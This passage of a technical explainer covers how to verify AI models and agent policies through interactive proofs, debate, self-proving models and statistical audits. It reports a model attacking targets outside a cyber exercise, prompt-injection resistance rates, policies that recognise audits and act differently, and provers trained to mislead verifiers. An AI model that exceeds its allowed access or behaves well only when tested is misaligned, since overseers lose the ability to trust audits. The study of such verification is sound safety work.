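3. If the two lists differ, the biologist picks one pair on which they differ, runs that experiment, and discards the list that got it wrong.
4. The biologist chooses the model that makes fewer mistakes on the remaining list.

One experiment is enough because an honest prover's list is entirely correct, so any list with an error must differ from it. By Hoeffding's inequality, 23,026 pairs give 99% confidence. Without provers, the biologist would have to run all 23,026 experiments. With a single prover, the biologist could spot-check the list, which takes on the order of 1/η experiments. In the new protocol, the honest prover still needs the result for every pair.

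### Sampling the inputs on which two models differ

An additive margin is of little use when both models are very accurate. If one model errs on one input in a billion and the other on two in a billion, a random sample of ordinary size will show no errors from either. Canetti and colleagues therefore also study a purely multiplicative guarantee, with η = 0 and α = 1 + ε.

Only the inputs on which the models differ matter for the comparison. A prover could supply some, but a dishonest one would pick those that favor the worse model. The certifiable sample protocol prevents this by letting the verifier choose at random. Suppose there are 2⁴⁰ equally likely inputs, or about 1.1 trillion, and the models differ on 1,000 of them:

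1. The verifier establishes, with the provers' help, that the number of such inputs is 1,000.
2. It picks a random number from 1 to 1,000, say 412, and asks for the 412th such input in numerical order.
3. It runs both models on the reply to confirm that they differ there, and establishes that they differ on exactly 411 earlier inputs.

The parties establish a count by repeatedly splitting the inputs in half, as in Aaronson and colleagues' method for checking a total of scores. One prover states the total for each half, and the other points to a half whose total is false, if there is one. After 40 rounds a single input remains, and the verifier checks the claim about it by running both models. The provers then swap roles.

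With one prover, the firm had to follow a random half each time and could miss the lie, so checking the claim about equal splits took 919 descents. An honest rival prover always leads the verifier to the lie, so one descent is enough.

If the inputs aren't equally likely, the verifier picks a random point on the scale of cumulative probability instead of a random rank.

When the models give yes-or-no answers, exactly one of them is right wherever they differ. If the worse model's loss is more than 1 + ε times the better one's, the better model is wrong on less than 1/(2 + ε) of the inputs where they differ, which is 47.6% for ε = 0.1. At that ε, the verifier can identify the better model with 95% confidence from 2,643 samples, however rarely the models differ. If the provers can look up the true answers, the verifier makes only one query to the ground truth, as in the simple protocol. The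 messages take on the order of (1 + 1/ε²) bits times a polynomial in the input length.

The verifier must know the probability of each input and be able to query the ground truth on inputs of its choice. Canetti and colleagues show that without either of these, the verifier needs at least on the order of 1/η random samples. For example, suppose the two models differ only on one input, which has probability η, and one model is perfect. A dishonest prover can claim that the other model is perfect, and a verifier that receives only random labeled examples can't refute this until that input appears. The method is therefore better suited to inputs drawn from an agreed distribution than to real situations whose frequency is unknown.

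### Errors of different sizes

Some loss functions measure how large an error is. A model that predicts prices may be right almost everywhere but wrong by a million dollars on one input, which a random sample of the inputs where the two models differ could easily miss. Canetti and colleagues therefore sample each input with a probability proportional to its likelihood multiplied by the distance between the two models' predictions. For each sampled input, the verifier computes each model's share of their combined error, then chooses the model with the smaller average share.

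This gives a weaker guarantee, with α = 3 + ε. Suppose the better model is off by $1 on average and the other by $4. Their predictions must then differ by at least $3 on average. The better model's average share of the error is therefore at most 1/3, so the verifier can recognize it. If the other model is off by only $2, the bound is 1, which doesn't show which model is better.

### What the honest prover has to compute

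To count the inputs on which two arbitrary models differ, the honest prover may have to try all 2ᵈ inputs of d bits. Canetti and colleagues prove that exponential work is unavoidable in general. If the provers can only run the models, each model might output 1 on a single secret input and 0 everywhere else. Finding either input takes on the order of 2ᵈ queries.

Under standard assumptions, even a complete description of both models doesn't help the verifier. The proof builds two models from a logical formula φ. One outputs 1 exactly when φ is true and its first variable is 1, and the other outputs 1 exactly when φ is true and its first variable is 0. One of the two is chosen at random as the ground truth. If some input makes φ true, exactly one model is perfect, and a multiplicative guarantee requires the verifier to find it. If no input does, the models are identical and the verifier can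 only guess. Running both sides of the protocol several times would therefore reveal whether φ can be true, which is an NP-hard problem.

The provers' work is feasible for models that depend on few features. If each model depends on at most ten known features, a prover has to try at most 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, even if an input has 100 features. An additive margin also avoids the exponential work, because the provers only have to label a sample.

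### Why human judgement is hard to verify

The ground truth may also be a person's opinion. Suppose the negotiating agent drafts a contract with 10,000 passages, and the agent's owner claims that a careful lawyer would find none of them misleading. Even one bad passage can matter. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions of dollars.

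Human judgement is what complexity theory calls an oracle, a black box that answers questions but whose inner steps nobody can check. Protocols such as sum-check can't handle it because their last step has the verifier evaluate a formula at a point that doesn't correspond to a real situation. There is no formula for what a lawyer finds misleading, and a lawyer can't judge a passage partway between two real ones. The theorem that interactive proofs cover every problem solvable in polynomial memory is false for computations that may consult an arbitrary oracle.

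Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient single-prover protocol works for all computations with an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain the intuition in *How to Avoid Debate*. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check them all. In the contract example, if only one passage is misleading, a firm that has a lawyer read 100 random passages has only a 1% chance of finding it.

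### Doubly efficient debate

A second prover could point out the bad passage, so the lawyer would only have to read that one. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate between two AI models as a safety method. They showed that debate can decide every problem solvable in polynomial memory, a result that also holds with an oracle. But their honest debater might need an exponential number of steps.

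Brown-Cohen and colleagues remove this requirement. One debater writes out a whole computation, including the answer a person would give to each question in it. The other points to a wrong step, and the verifier checks only that step. If the computation takes T steps and S units of memory, the honest debater needs on the order of T·log T steps and the verifier on the order of S·log T. For a computation with a billion steps and 1,000 units of memory, the verifier needs about 30,000 steps, ignoring constants. The verifier asks for a constant number of human judgements, however many the computation uses. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

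The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that log₂ s + 3 bits are enough for a computation with s logic gates. For a billion gates, the judge reads 30 bits to learn which gate the second debater disputes, and three more for that gate's claimed output and two inputs. The judge must read at least log₂ n bits if the result depends on all n bits of the input, so the bound can't improve much.

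The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- At least one debater is honest.
- The debaters can predict what people would answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect models to learn this in training, where only the verifier's questions take up human time.
- The reasoning can be written out in steps that people could have checked, given enough time.

The basic theorem also assumes that a person always answers the same question the same way. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend it to judgements that vary at random, under further conditions.

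A dishonest debater may also make an argument whose flaw is so hard to find that the honest debater can't name the bad step. This isn't a problem in the basic theorem, because the debaters have explicit instructions and the honest one can repeat the computation. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras) proposes a different protocol for arguments that neither debater can check in full.

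### When one prover is enough

Chen and colleagues argue that debate's assumptions, particularly that one of the models is truthful, may be unrealistic. They show that a single prover is enough under either of two conditions.

Under the first condition, the computation is ε-robust, meaning its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A false result therefore requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be false, which the verifier can detect by spot-checking. In one version, the prover commits to the full list of questions and answers by sending a short hash of the list. The prover then gives a cryptographic proof that the computation, run with these answers, produces the claimed result. The verifier opens random entries of the list and asks a person those questions. If ε is 1%, 459 judgements expose a false claim with 99% probability, whether the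 list has 10,000 entries or a million.

The proof is harder if some questions depend on earlier answers, because one early lie can change every later question. For protocols sound against provers with unlimited computing power, Chen and colleagues deal with this by having the prover first send a checksum for each round of questions. The definition of robustness also becomes stricter, since the result must stay the same even if a wrong early answer changes later questions.

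The second condition is that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field, which makes one query enough. The prover commits to a polynomial G that encodes the questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random number u and queries the oracle to check whether F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If any recorded answer is wrong, F differs from the polynomial that gives the right answers, and the two agree at few points. With a million questions, an oracle of degree 100 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, a random u misses the error with probability below 10⁻³⁰.

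However, G(u) is almost never one of the original questions, so this protocol has the same difficulty with human judges as sum-check. It is better suited to databases, which can always be extended to low-degree polynomials, but the verifier needs a trusted way to evaluate the extension.

The table shows the order of the number of oracle queries for a fixed probability of error, leaving out logarithmic factors.

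| Protocol | Condition | Verifier's queries | Sound against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubly efficient debate | One honest debater | Constant | Any prover |
| One prover, questions fixed in advance | ε-robust | 1/ε | Any prover |
| One prover, r rounds of questions | ε-robust | r/ε | Any prover |
| One prover, r rounds, with cryptography | ε-robust | 1/ε | Polynomial-time provers |
| One prover, with cryptography | Low-degree oracle | 1 | Polynomial-time provers |

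### One honest prover or a robust result

Robustness is a property of the task, so the verifier can sometimes establish it before interacting with any prover. The claim that a lawyer would approve most of the contract's passages is robust to 1% of the answers being wrong, unless the share approved is within a percentage point of half. The claim that no passage is misleading isn't robust, because a single wrong answer can change the result.

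Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by rephrasing questions or taking a majority vote among several people, and leave a formal account to future work. Voting reduces random errors but doesn't help much against a prover that chooses where to lie. If three lawyers judge each of the 10,000 passages, changing two of the 30,000 answers is still enough to hide a misleading passage.

Debate can settle such claims, but it fails if both provers give the same false answer, since the verifier then has no disagreement to check. Two copies of one model might do this without colluding, because they have the same blind spots. The verifier can spot-check answers the provers agree on, but this finds only frequent errors.

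Opposing interests may make the assumption of honesty more realistic. Canetti and colleagues suggest giving a prover a large reward if the verifier adopts its model or if it exposes a rival's inconsistency, and harshly penalising the prover caught. Competing providers already use a related protocol commercially. For the contract, the firm could pay a rival of the agent's owner for each misleading passage the rival finds. This works only if the rival is good enough to find these passages and the lawyer's verdict is predictable. If lawyers often disagree about what is misleading, a mismatch no longer proves that anyone lied, as with the scoring disagreements in audits.

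## Models trained to prove each answer

An audit can show that the negotiating agent breaks a promise in under 1% of situations, but not whether the offer the firm has just received is one of the exceptions. Test scores for other models have the same limitation. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a student who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. The model scores 90% on algebra tests, but that doesn't guarantee that any particular answer is correct. Asking the model to explain its answer may not help, because it might argue convincingly for a wrong one.

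### Self-proving models

Amit and colleagues propose training the model to prove each answer. A self-proving model gives an answer y to an input x, then responds to a verifier's questions about the answer. People design the verifier, an efficient algorithm, for one task, such as a particular kind of calculation, and prove mathematically that it is complete and sound on every input. The probability that it accepts a wrong answer is at most s, a small number called the soundness error.

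The model itself only has to succeed on most inputs. Its verifiability is

P[the verifier accepts y], for a random input x from D and the model's answer y

If a model's verifiability is 95%, at least 95% − s of its answers are correct. Verifiability depends on D, so the model may prove fewer answers on unfamiliar inputs. The soundness error is the same for every input, including those an adversary picks. A user who acts only on accepted answers therefore doesn't need to trust the model or know how its developer trained it. But the user has to run the verifier for every answer, whereas PAC verification checks a model once.

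### Two training methods

The first method, transcript learning, trains the model on transcripts of successful proofs, each containing an input, the correct answer, and an exchange that the verifier accepted. The model generates text in small units called tokens, and the probability that it reproduces the prover's side of a transcript is the product of the probabilities it gives to each of the prover's tokens. Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase this product. The verifier accepts whenever the model reproduces an accepted transcript, so the average probability of reproducing one is a lower bound on verifiability.

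Long proofs are harder to learn from transcripts. A model that gets each token right 95% of the time reproduces a 20-token proof 36% of the time and a 100-token proof 0.6% of the time. Amit and colleagues prove that transcript learning succeeds with a number of samples proportional to the square of the proof's length. Their result assumes that the average probability of reproducing a transcript is a concave function of the model's parameters, which is not generally true of neural networks.

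The transcripts can come from an honest prover that runs in a reasonable time. If finding a proof is hard, one may be able to start from the proof and construct a matching input. For example, some cryptographic systems need a large prime p together with the prime factors of p − 1. Factoring p − 1 is hard, but one can choose the factors first and then test whether their product plus 1 is prime. The factors 2, 3, 5 and 7 give 210, and 211 is prime. But inputs constructed this way may differ from those the model receives in use.

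The second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, needs no transcripts. The model answers a random input and tries to prove its answer to a copy of the verifier. Training makes the tokens the model just produced more likely if the verifier accepts, and changes nothing if it rejects. On average, each step moves the parameters in the direction that increases verifiability fastest. The model must already succeed sometimes to have anything to learn from, so Amit and colleagues suggest starting with transcript learning.

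Developers now widely use similar methods. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) describes training against automatically checkable outcomes as the dominant way to improve language models after their initial training.

### Proving greatest common divisors

Amit and colleagues tested both methods on a small language model with 6.3 million parameters. The model had to find the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers up to 10,000 and prove the answer with two more integers, called Bézout coefficients.

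For 212 and 159, the GCD is 53 and the coefficients can be 1 and −1. The verifier checks that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs. These checks are enough because every common divisor of 212 and 159 also divides 53, so none can be larger. A false answer never passes, so the soundness error is zero. For example, 1 divides both numbers, but every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53, so no integer coefficients give 1.

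| Training | Correct answers | Answers proved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The tests used 1,000 pairs of integers that were not in the training data. Learning to give proofs barely affected accuracy, but a model could be right almost every time and still fail to prove many of its answers. Verifier feedback raised the share of proved answers from under 50% to about 78%, but the run took more than a month on one graphics processor.

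The models did best when the training transcripts included intermediate steps of the Euclidean algorithm, a standard way to compute the coefficients. These runs took about 75 minutes each. The models also proved answers for pairs that need more steps than the transcripts contained, so they had learned to do more than copy a fixed number of steps.

The experiment shows that the training methods work on a simple task, for which an ordinary program can already produce every proof. It does not test how well they work when proofs are hard to find. Each task also required its own model, and Amit and colleagues leave to future work a general model that can satisfy many verifiers.

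### When the verifier also learns

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier. In a prover-verifier game, which Cem Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, the verifier is a second model that learns alongside the prover. The verifier is trained to judge claims correctly, and the prover is trained to get its claims accepted even when they are false. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) extends these games to several rounds of questions and several provers.

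In these games, soundness depends on how training turns out. A verifier may learn to reject wrong answers from the prover it trained with but still accept them from a different one. Training can also get stuck. If the verifier ignores the prover's messages, training doesn't push the prover to make them useful, and while they remain useless, the verifier doesn't learn to use them.

Hammond and Adam-Day avoid this second problem in theory by having the verifier choose its strategy first, knowing that the prover will respond with whatever strategy is best for itself. A stable outcome of such a game is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. If each side's loss depends on its worst case over all inputs, the two strategies form a valid interactive proof exactly when they are approximately a Stackelberg equilibrium. This equivalence fails for Anil and colleagues' original game, in which the prover sends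 a single message.

Finding the equilibrium is difficult. Ordinary training reduces average loss on a finite set of examples, but a low average is weak evidence about the worst case. Training may also settle on strategies that are better than similar ones but not the best overall. Afterward, there is no simple way to confirm that the verifier has reached the equilibrium.

Hammond and Adam-Day tested their protocols on 4,877 programming problems. Each problem had two solutions, one with a subtle bug inserted by GPT-4o-mini. The median bug changed only seven characters. GPT-4o, the prover, argued that the code was correct whether or not it was. GPT-4o-mini, the verifier, asked questions before judging the code. Both models went through eight rounds of training on their own successful conversations.

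On new problems, the verifier was about 11% more accurate than a copy of GPT-4o-mini trained to judge code on its own. Part of this advantage arose because the lone verifier rejected too much code at first, and training it only on its correct verdicts made this worse. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of its verdicts with the true ones during training, its accuracy rose sharply, while the average accuracy of the interactive protocols changed little. They warn that the method in its current form doesn't guarantee safety, and that it trains a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

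A learned verifier can have its own guarantee under some conditions. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) studies verifiers that, for most problems from a given distribution, accept no faulty reasoning, whoever wrote it. This is stronger than being right on average about typical reasoning, but weaker than a fixed verifier's guarantee, which covers every problem.

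A language model used as a verifier without such training can fail when the questions are too hard for it. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a verifier model questioned a prover model about its answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the verifier's verdicts were little better than chance.

### How well language models prove claims

With a fixed verifier, the remaining question is whether a model can play the honest prover. Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof*, introduced a benchmark, MERLIN-BENCH, that measures this. It has 100 tasks in three groups:

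- In 36 tasks, the agent sends a single certificate. One task is to find the most that a transport network can carry. The certificate contains a shipping plan and a set of roads that every route must cross. If the roads' total capacity equals the amount shipped, no plan can carry more.
- In 40 tasks, the agent answers a series of random challenges. These include the proof that two graphs are not isomorphic and the sum-check protocol, with up to 400 rounds.
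- In 24 tasks, the agent writes a proof for Lean, Dafny or DRAT, which are existing systems for checking mathematics, software and logic.

In the second group, a false claim would pass with probability below 2⁻²³, or about one in eight million. Each task has a hidden structure that makes the honest prover's work feasible. Agents could write and run code, but had one attempt and ten minutes per task.

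| Model | Certificates (36) | Challenges (40) | Existing systems (24) | Total (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 24 | 14 | 62 |
| Claude 5 Opus | 24 | 18 | 17 | 59 |
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 21 | 13 | 19 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 20 | 9 | 9 | 38 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 16 | 12 | 8 | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 16 | 10 | 9 | 35 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 |
| GLM 5.3 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 32 |
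| GLM 5.3 Flash | 18 | 8 | 5 | 31 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 | 3 | 3 | 22 |

Some failures had little to do with mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 16 tasks in the second group, but it had found essentially the right method in eight of them. GPT-5.6 Terra made procedural errors, such as sending a malformed message or losing track of the exchange, in 45% of its attempts. Hints about each task's hidden structure raised Terra's score in this group from 9 to 22. On 18 of the certificate tasks, Sol's score fell from 12 to 2 when it could not run code.

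These scores are for tasks that Shu and colleagues selected for difficulty. They kept a task only if GPT-5.6 Sol could complete it with a reference solution and at least one weaker model failed without one. All the claims were true, so the benchmark tests how often agents can prove true claims. The mathematics of the protocols provides the assurance that agents can't prove false ones.

### Proofs for a policy's actions

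The negotiating agent could attach to each action a proof that it obeys a stated rule. Because many actions may obey the same rule, this would use Amit and colleagues' extension of their definition to tasks with more than one correct answer. The firm would run the verifier itself and ignore any action without a valid proof. Each action that broke the rule would then be accepted with probability at most s, even if the policy often proposed such actions.

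Suppose the agent has promised to ship as much grain as its transport network can carry, and offers 900 tons a day. The firm may not be able to calculate the maximum for a large network. But it can check the promise by simple arithmetic if the agent sends a plan for shipping 900 tons and a set of roads with a total capacity of 900 tons, where every route uses at least one road in the set.

The verifier needs a precise statement of the rule and the facts it refers to. In the example, both parties must agree on a record of the roads and their capacities, because the proof would be worthless if the agent could invent them. A rule against misleading offers depends on human judgement, so it would need either a formal substitute or a method such as debate.

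A formal substitute for the parties' intent may allow actions they meant to forbid. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* addresses a similar problem in software with a separate audit of the submitted work, whose result overrides the verifier's.

### When no proof arrives

A missing proof doesn't show that an answer is wrong. In the GCD experiment, transcript learning alone left 39.7% of answers unproved, and about 97% of those were correct. Even with intermediate steps in the transcripts, about 65% of the unproved answers were correct. Amit and colleagues suggest asking the model again or finding a better one.

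Repeated attempts give a dishonest prover more chances to get a false claim accepted. If the soundness error is one in eight million, the probability that at least one of a million such attempts succeeds is up to about 12%. The firm should limit the number of attempts or use a verifier with a smaller error. For the GCD and the transport network, the soundness error is zero, so retrying doesn't help a dishonest prover.

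*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a protocol in which a person questions a language model about a claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails or if the rounds run out before enough checks have passed. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give a true claim more chances to fail. If a true claim passes each check with probability 98%, independently, it passes all ten of ten checks only about 82% of the time.

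For a policy, rejection means that the proposed action doesn't take place, so the parties need to agree on what happens instead. The agent might repeat its last proved offer or refer the decision to a person. This fallback must obey the rule too, and even doing nothing can break it, for example if the agent has promised to reply within a day. An agent that can't prove its actions in 4% of situations would use the fallback each time, so its owner would have to decide whether the guarantee is worth the lost deals.

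## What can be certified about a disclosed policy across situations

A proof attached to an action covers only that action. Before bargaining, the firm may also want to know how the negotiating agent behaves in all possible situations. If the owner promises that the agent "keeps its word", the parties have to turn that promise into a precise claim before they can check it.

### From a promise to a claim

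The parties have to agree on four things:

- The policy, which includes the network's weights and everything else that affects the agent's actions, such as its standing instructions, its tools, the filters on its output and its source of random numbers.
- The set of situations, for example all negotiations over grain deliveries in which the agent has made a written promise.
- The distribution, meaning how likely each of these situations is in the audit.
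- The evaluation rule, for example 1 if the agent delivers late or delivers less grain than it promised, and 0 otherwise.

The form of the claim determines which protocol the firm can use. The table sorts claims into five kinds. Every certificate has a small probability of error, which the table omits.

| Kind of claim | Example | Protocol | What a certificate establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate | The agent breaks a promise in under 1% of situations | Random situations, with spot checks of the owner's scores | The rate on the agreed distribution is within the tolerance |
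| Conditional rate | The agent breaks under 1% of the promises it makes | Two average rates, or random situations that all involve a promise | The rate among situations with a promise is within the tolerance |
| Near-optimality in a class | The agent picks the right action almost as often as the best policy in a stated class | PAC verification | The policy's loss is close to the lowest in the class, or to a fixed multiple of it |
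| Structural property | The agent never refuses an offer better than one it would accept | Property testing or a proof of proximity | The policy differs from one with the property in at most a fraction ε of situations |
| Every situation | The agent never breaks a promise | Sum-check on open weights, or a proof for each action | No violation exists, or no accepted action is a violation |

Some claims that sound universal become averages when the parties make them checkable. For example, the owner may claim that rewording an offer never changes the agent's decision. Couteau and colleagues treat such a claim as a rate. A generator produces pairs of an offer and its reworded version, and the evaluation rule gives 1 if the agent decides differently on the two. A certified rate of 0.1% means that a random rewording changes about one decision in 1,000. A counterparty who tries 10,000 rewordings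 of the same offer may still find one that changes the decision.

### When the counterparty picks the situation

A certified rate applies to the distribution of situations in the audit. But the agent's owner, who is the firm's counterparty, can influence which situations arise in use, for example by choosing when to negotiate and over what. The owner may also know in which situations its agent breaks promises.

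Let P(x) be the probability of situation x in the audit, Q(x) its probability in use, and f(x) the probability that the policy fails in it. Suppose the counterparty can make any situation at most L times likelier than in the audit, so that Q(x) ≤ L·P(x) for every x. Then

failure rate in use = Σ Q(x)·f(x) ≤ L · Σ P(x)·f(x) = L × failure rate in the audit

If the certified rate is 0.1% and L is 100, the agent fails in at most 10% of the situations it meets in use. Without further information about the policy, no tighter bound is possible, because the failures may have a total probability of 0.1% in the audit, and the owner can make exactly those situations 100 times more likely in use.

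The firm can use the bound to decide whether to rely on the agent. Suppose a promise earns the firm $1,000 if the agent keeps it and costs $9,000 if the agent breaks it. The firm profits on average from relying on such promises if the agent breaks fewer than 10% of them. With a certified rate of 0.1%, this holds as long as L is below 100.

L depends on how much the counterparty controls. If the owner chooses a product that has a 1% probability in the audit and the rest is left to chance as before, L is 100. If the owner also picks the month, and all 12 months are equally likely for that product, L is 1,200 and the bound exceeds 100%. If a counterparty sees k random situations and enters the one it likes best, L is at most k. With 100 situations and a failure rate of 0.1%, it has a 9.5% chance of finding at least one failure, just under the bound of 10%.

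The bound is useless if the counterparty can pick one rare situation at will. Suppose the situation has a probability of one in a million in the audit, and the owner can make it certain. L is then a million, and multiplying it by 0.1% gives a bound of 100,000%. An agent that fails only in this situation would pass almost any audit and then fail every time the owner created it. To get a bound of 10% against this much control, the firm would have to certify a failure rate of one in ten million, which requires testing about 30 million random situations without a failure.

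Disclosure can help an adversary as well as the firm, because anyone with a copy of the policy can search for failures in private. At a failure rate of 0.1%, a search through random situations takes 1,000 attempts on average to find one.

The total variation bound, which adds the distance between two distributions to the certified rate, is better for small changes that introduce new situations. If 1% of real situations never occur in the audit and the rest occur in the same proportions, no finite L exists, but the total variation bound gives 1.1%. But when L is 100, the distance can reach 99%, so the total variation bound is useless. The firm can also combine the two bounds. If the distribution in use is within τ of one that satisfies the limit L, the failure rate is at most L times the certified rate, plus τ.

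Small changes in a situation can greatly change a model's behavior. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute gave the model difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out access more explicitly. An audit that used the more explicit instructions 99% of the time would find a rate of about 0.5%, but someone whose instructions never mentioned internet access would see a rate of 12%.

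An adversary is also more likely to succeed with repeated attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against attackers who could adapt their approach over several turns, and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of n attempts. In a separate test, the model resisted 99.79% of attempts to redirect it with malicious instructions hidden in outside content. If these attempts were independent, it would have about an 81% chance of resisting 100 in a row.

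When the firm can't limit L, it needs a guarantee that doesn't depend on the distribution. Sum-check, a proof for each action, and self-correction for functions with a suitable structure can all provide one.

### Randomized policies

If a policy chooses its actions at random, one action doesn't reveal its probability. When the agent keeps a promise once in a particular situation, the firm can't tell whether it would do so 60% or 100% of the time. The firm can estimate the probability to within five percentage points with 95% confidence by running the policy 738 times in that one situation.

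The firm doesn't need these repeated runs to estimate an average rate. If it draws random situations and runs the policy once in each, the share of broken promises is an unbiased estimate of the average probability, and the usual sample sizes apply. But different policies can have the same average. One agent might break its promise with probability 1% in every situation, while another always breaks it in a fixed 1% of situations and never in the rest. The firm can't distinguish them with one run per situation, but a counterparty who picks the situation can make the second agent fail every time and the first only 1% of the time.

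Running each situation twice distinguishes the two agents. With 299 random situations, there is a 95% chance that the second agent breaks its promise on both runs of at least one situation, compared with 3% for the first agent.

Current models are often inconsistent from one run to the next, even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by researchers at Google, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four related prompts. The models could solve nearly all the questions when given several tries, but they were substantially inconsistent across repeated tries and small changes in a question. The inconsistency was concentrated in basic visual perception, where extra reasoning helped little. An audit with one run per situation would therefore overstate how many situations such a model handles dependably.

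Some policies output a probability for each action, which a firm with the weights can read directly. This is harder for an agent that reasons in text before it acts, because the probability of an action is a sum over all the chains of reasoning that could lead to it, and there are far too many to add up.

Spot checks also have to change, because a randomized policy can give an honest owner and the firm different actions in the same situation. The parties can treat the random numbers as part of the situation, which makes the policy deterministic. In use, however, an owner who picked the random numbers could try 100 sets and keep the one that suits it best, which multiplies L by up to 100. To prevent this, the owner can first commit to a random number by sending a hash of it. The firm then sends its own number, and the agent uses the sum of the two modulo a suitable number.

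### Memory and long situations

A situation contains everything the agent knows when it acts, so a policy that remembers earlier offers is still a function from situations to actions. But the agent and its counterparty help create the situations the agent faces later. Suppose the counterparty can make any reply at most twice as likely in each round as it was in the audit. Over ten rounds these factors multiply, so L can reach 2¹⁰, or 1,024. A certified rate of 0.1% per negotiation then gives no useful bound, because 1,024 times 0.1% is more than 100%.

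Some agents also keep notes from one negotiation to the next. Such an agent could honor its promises in its first 1,000 negotiations and break them afterward, and an audit that started every test with an empty memory would miss this. If the agent kept its notes from test to test, its scores would no longer be independent, so Hoeffding's inequality wouldn't apply. The firm can instead start every test from a copy of the memory the agent will have when it is deployed. The certificate then covers the agent only with that memory, so the agent needs a new certificate after its notes change.

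Long situations make each sample harder to get, though they don't require larger samples. A negotiation that lasts six months is hard to run 299 times. The firm could audit individual steps instead. If a negotiation has T steps and the agent breaks a promise at a fraction p of them on average, the probability of at least one broken promise is at most T·p. To keep this bound below 1% for 500 steps, p must be below 0.002%. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 150,000 audited steps without a broken promise, and these steps must follow realistic histories.

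OpenAI did something similar for GPT-6 Astra. It took 54,218 past internal coding tasks, kept each conversation up to the last turn, and had the new model produce that turn while another model simulated its tools' responses. A monitoring system flagged 34 of the results (0.063%) for serious misbehavior, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Real histories make the situations more realistic, but other models produced these histories, so the method doesn't measure how often the new model would get itself into a difficult situation over a long task. OpenAI also warns that its internal tasks differ from those of outside users.

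### Whether the audited policy is the one in use

A certificate is useful to the firm only if the owner deploys the policy that passed the audit. Publishing the weights doesn't establish this, because other parts of a system can change how the system behaves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products built on the same model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available by application to approved organizations for beneficial work in these areas.

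Sometimes the model that answers isn't the one the user selected. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Anthropic's apps sent flagged prompts for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. The coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log event, so evaluators had to search the logs to see which model had done each task.

Auditors may also test a configuration that the public never uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports tests of the model as an agent without the additional safeguards the company applies in production. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports different refusal rates among several variants with the same underlying model in a test about evading biological screening. With system-level filters off, an early variant rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that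 refused every request. Every variant with full production safeguards also refused every request. Testing without safeguards is a sensible way to study the model itself, but the resulting refusal rate doesn't describe the complete system.

If the firm has a copy of the entire policy, it can run the copy on each real situation with the same random numbers and compare the actions. If a substitute policy acts differently in 1% of situations, the firm would notice within 299 independent negotiations with probability 95%, although perhaps only after the substitute had broken a promise.

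This check requires the firm to know everything the agent knew, which may include the owner's lowest acceptable price. Cryptographic proofs of inference can in principle avoid this disclosure. The owner publishes a hash of the model before the audit, then proves that this model produced each action, without revealing the private inputs. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) names zkLLM and ZKML as systems for such proofs. The proof would have to cover the policy's filters, memory and routing as well as its network.

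### When a policy recognizes an audit

Even if the owner deploys exactly the audited policy, it may behave differently in use because it can detect when it is being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. The cues that reveal a test are part of the situation. If every audit situation contains such a cue and no real situation does, the real situations have probability zero in the audit. Then no finite L exists, and the certified rate gives no information about real use. If 1% of audit situations contain no cues and otherwise resemble real ones, L is 100.

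If a model recognizes that it is being tested, the certified rate can be too low or too high. As Li and colleagues explain, a model may behave well because it is in a test, or behave badly because it believes its actions in a simulation have no consequences. The firm therefore can't correct for this by assuming real behavior is always worse.

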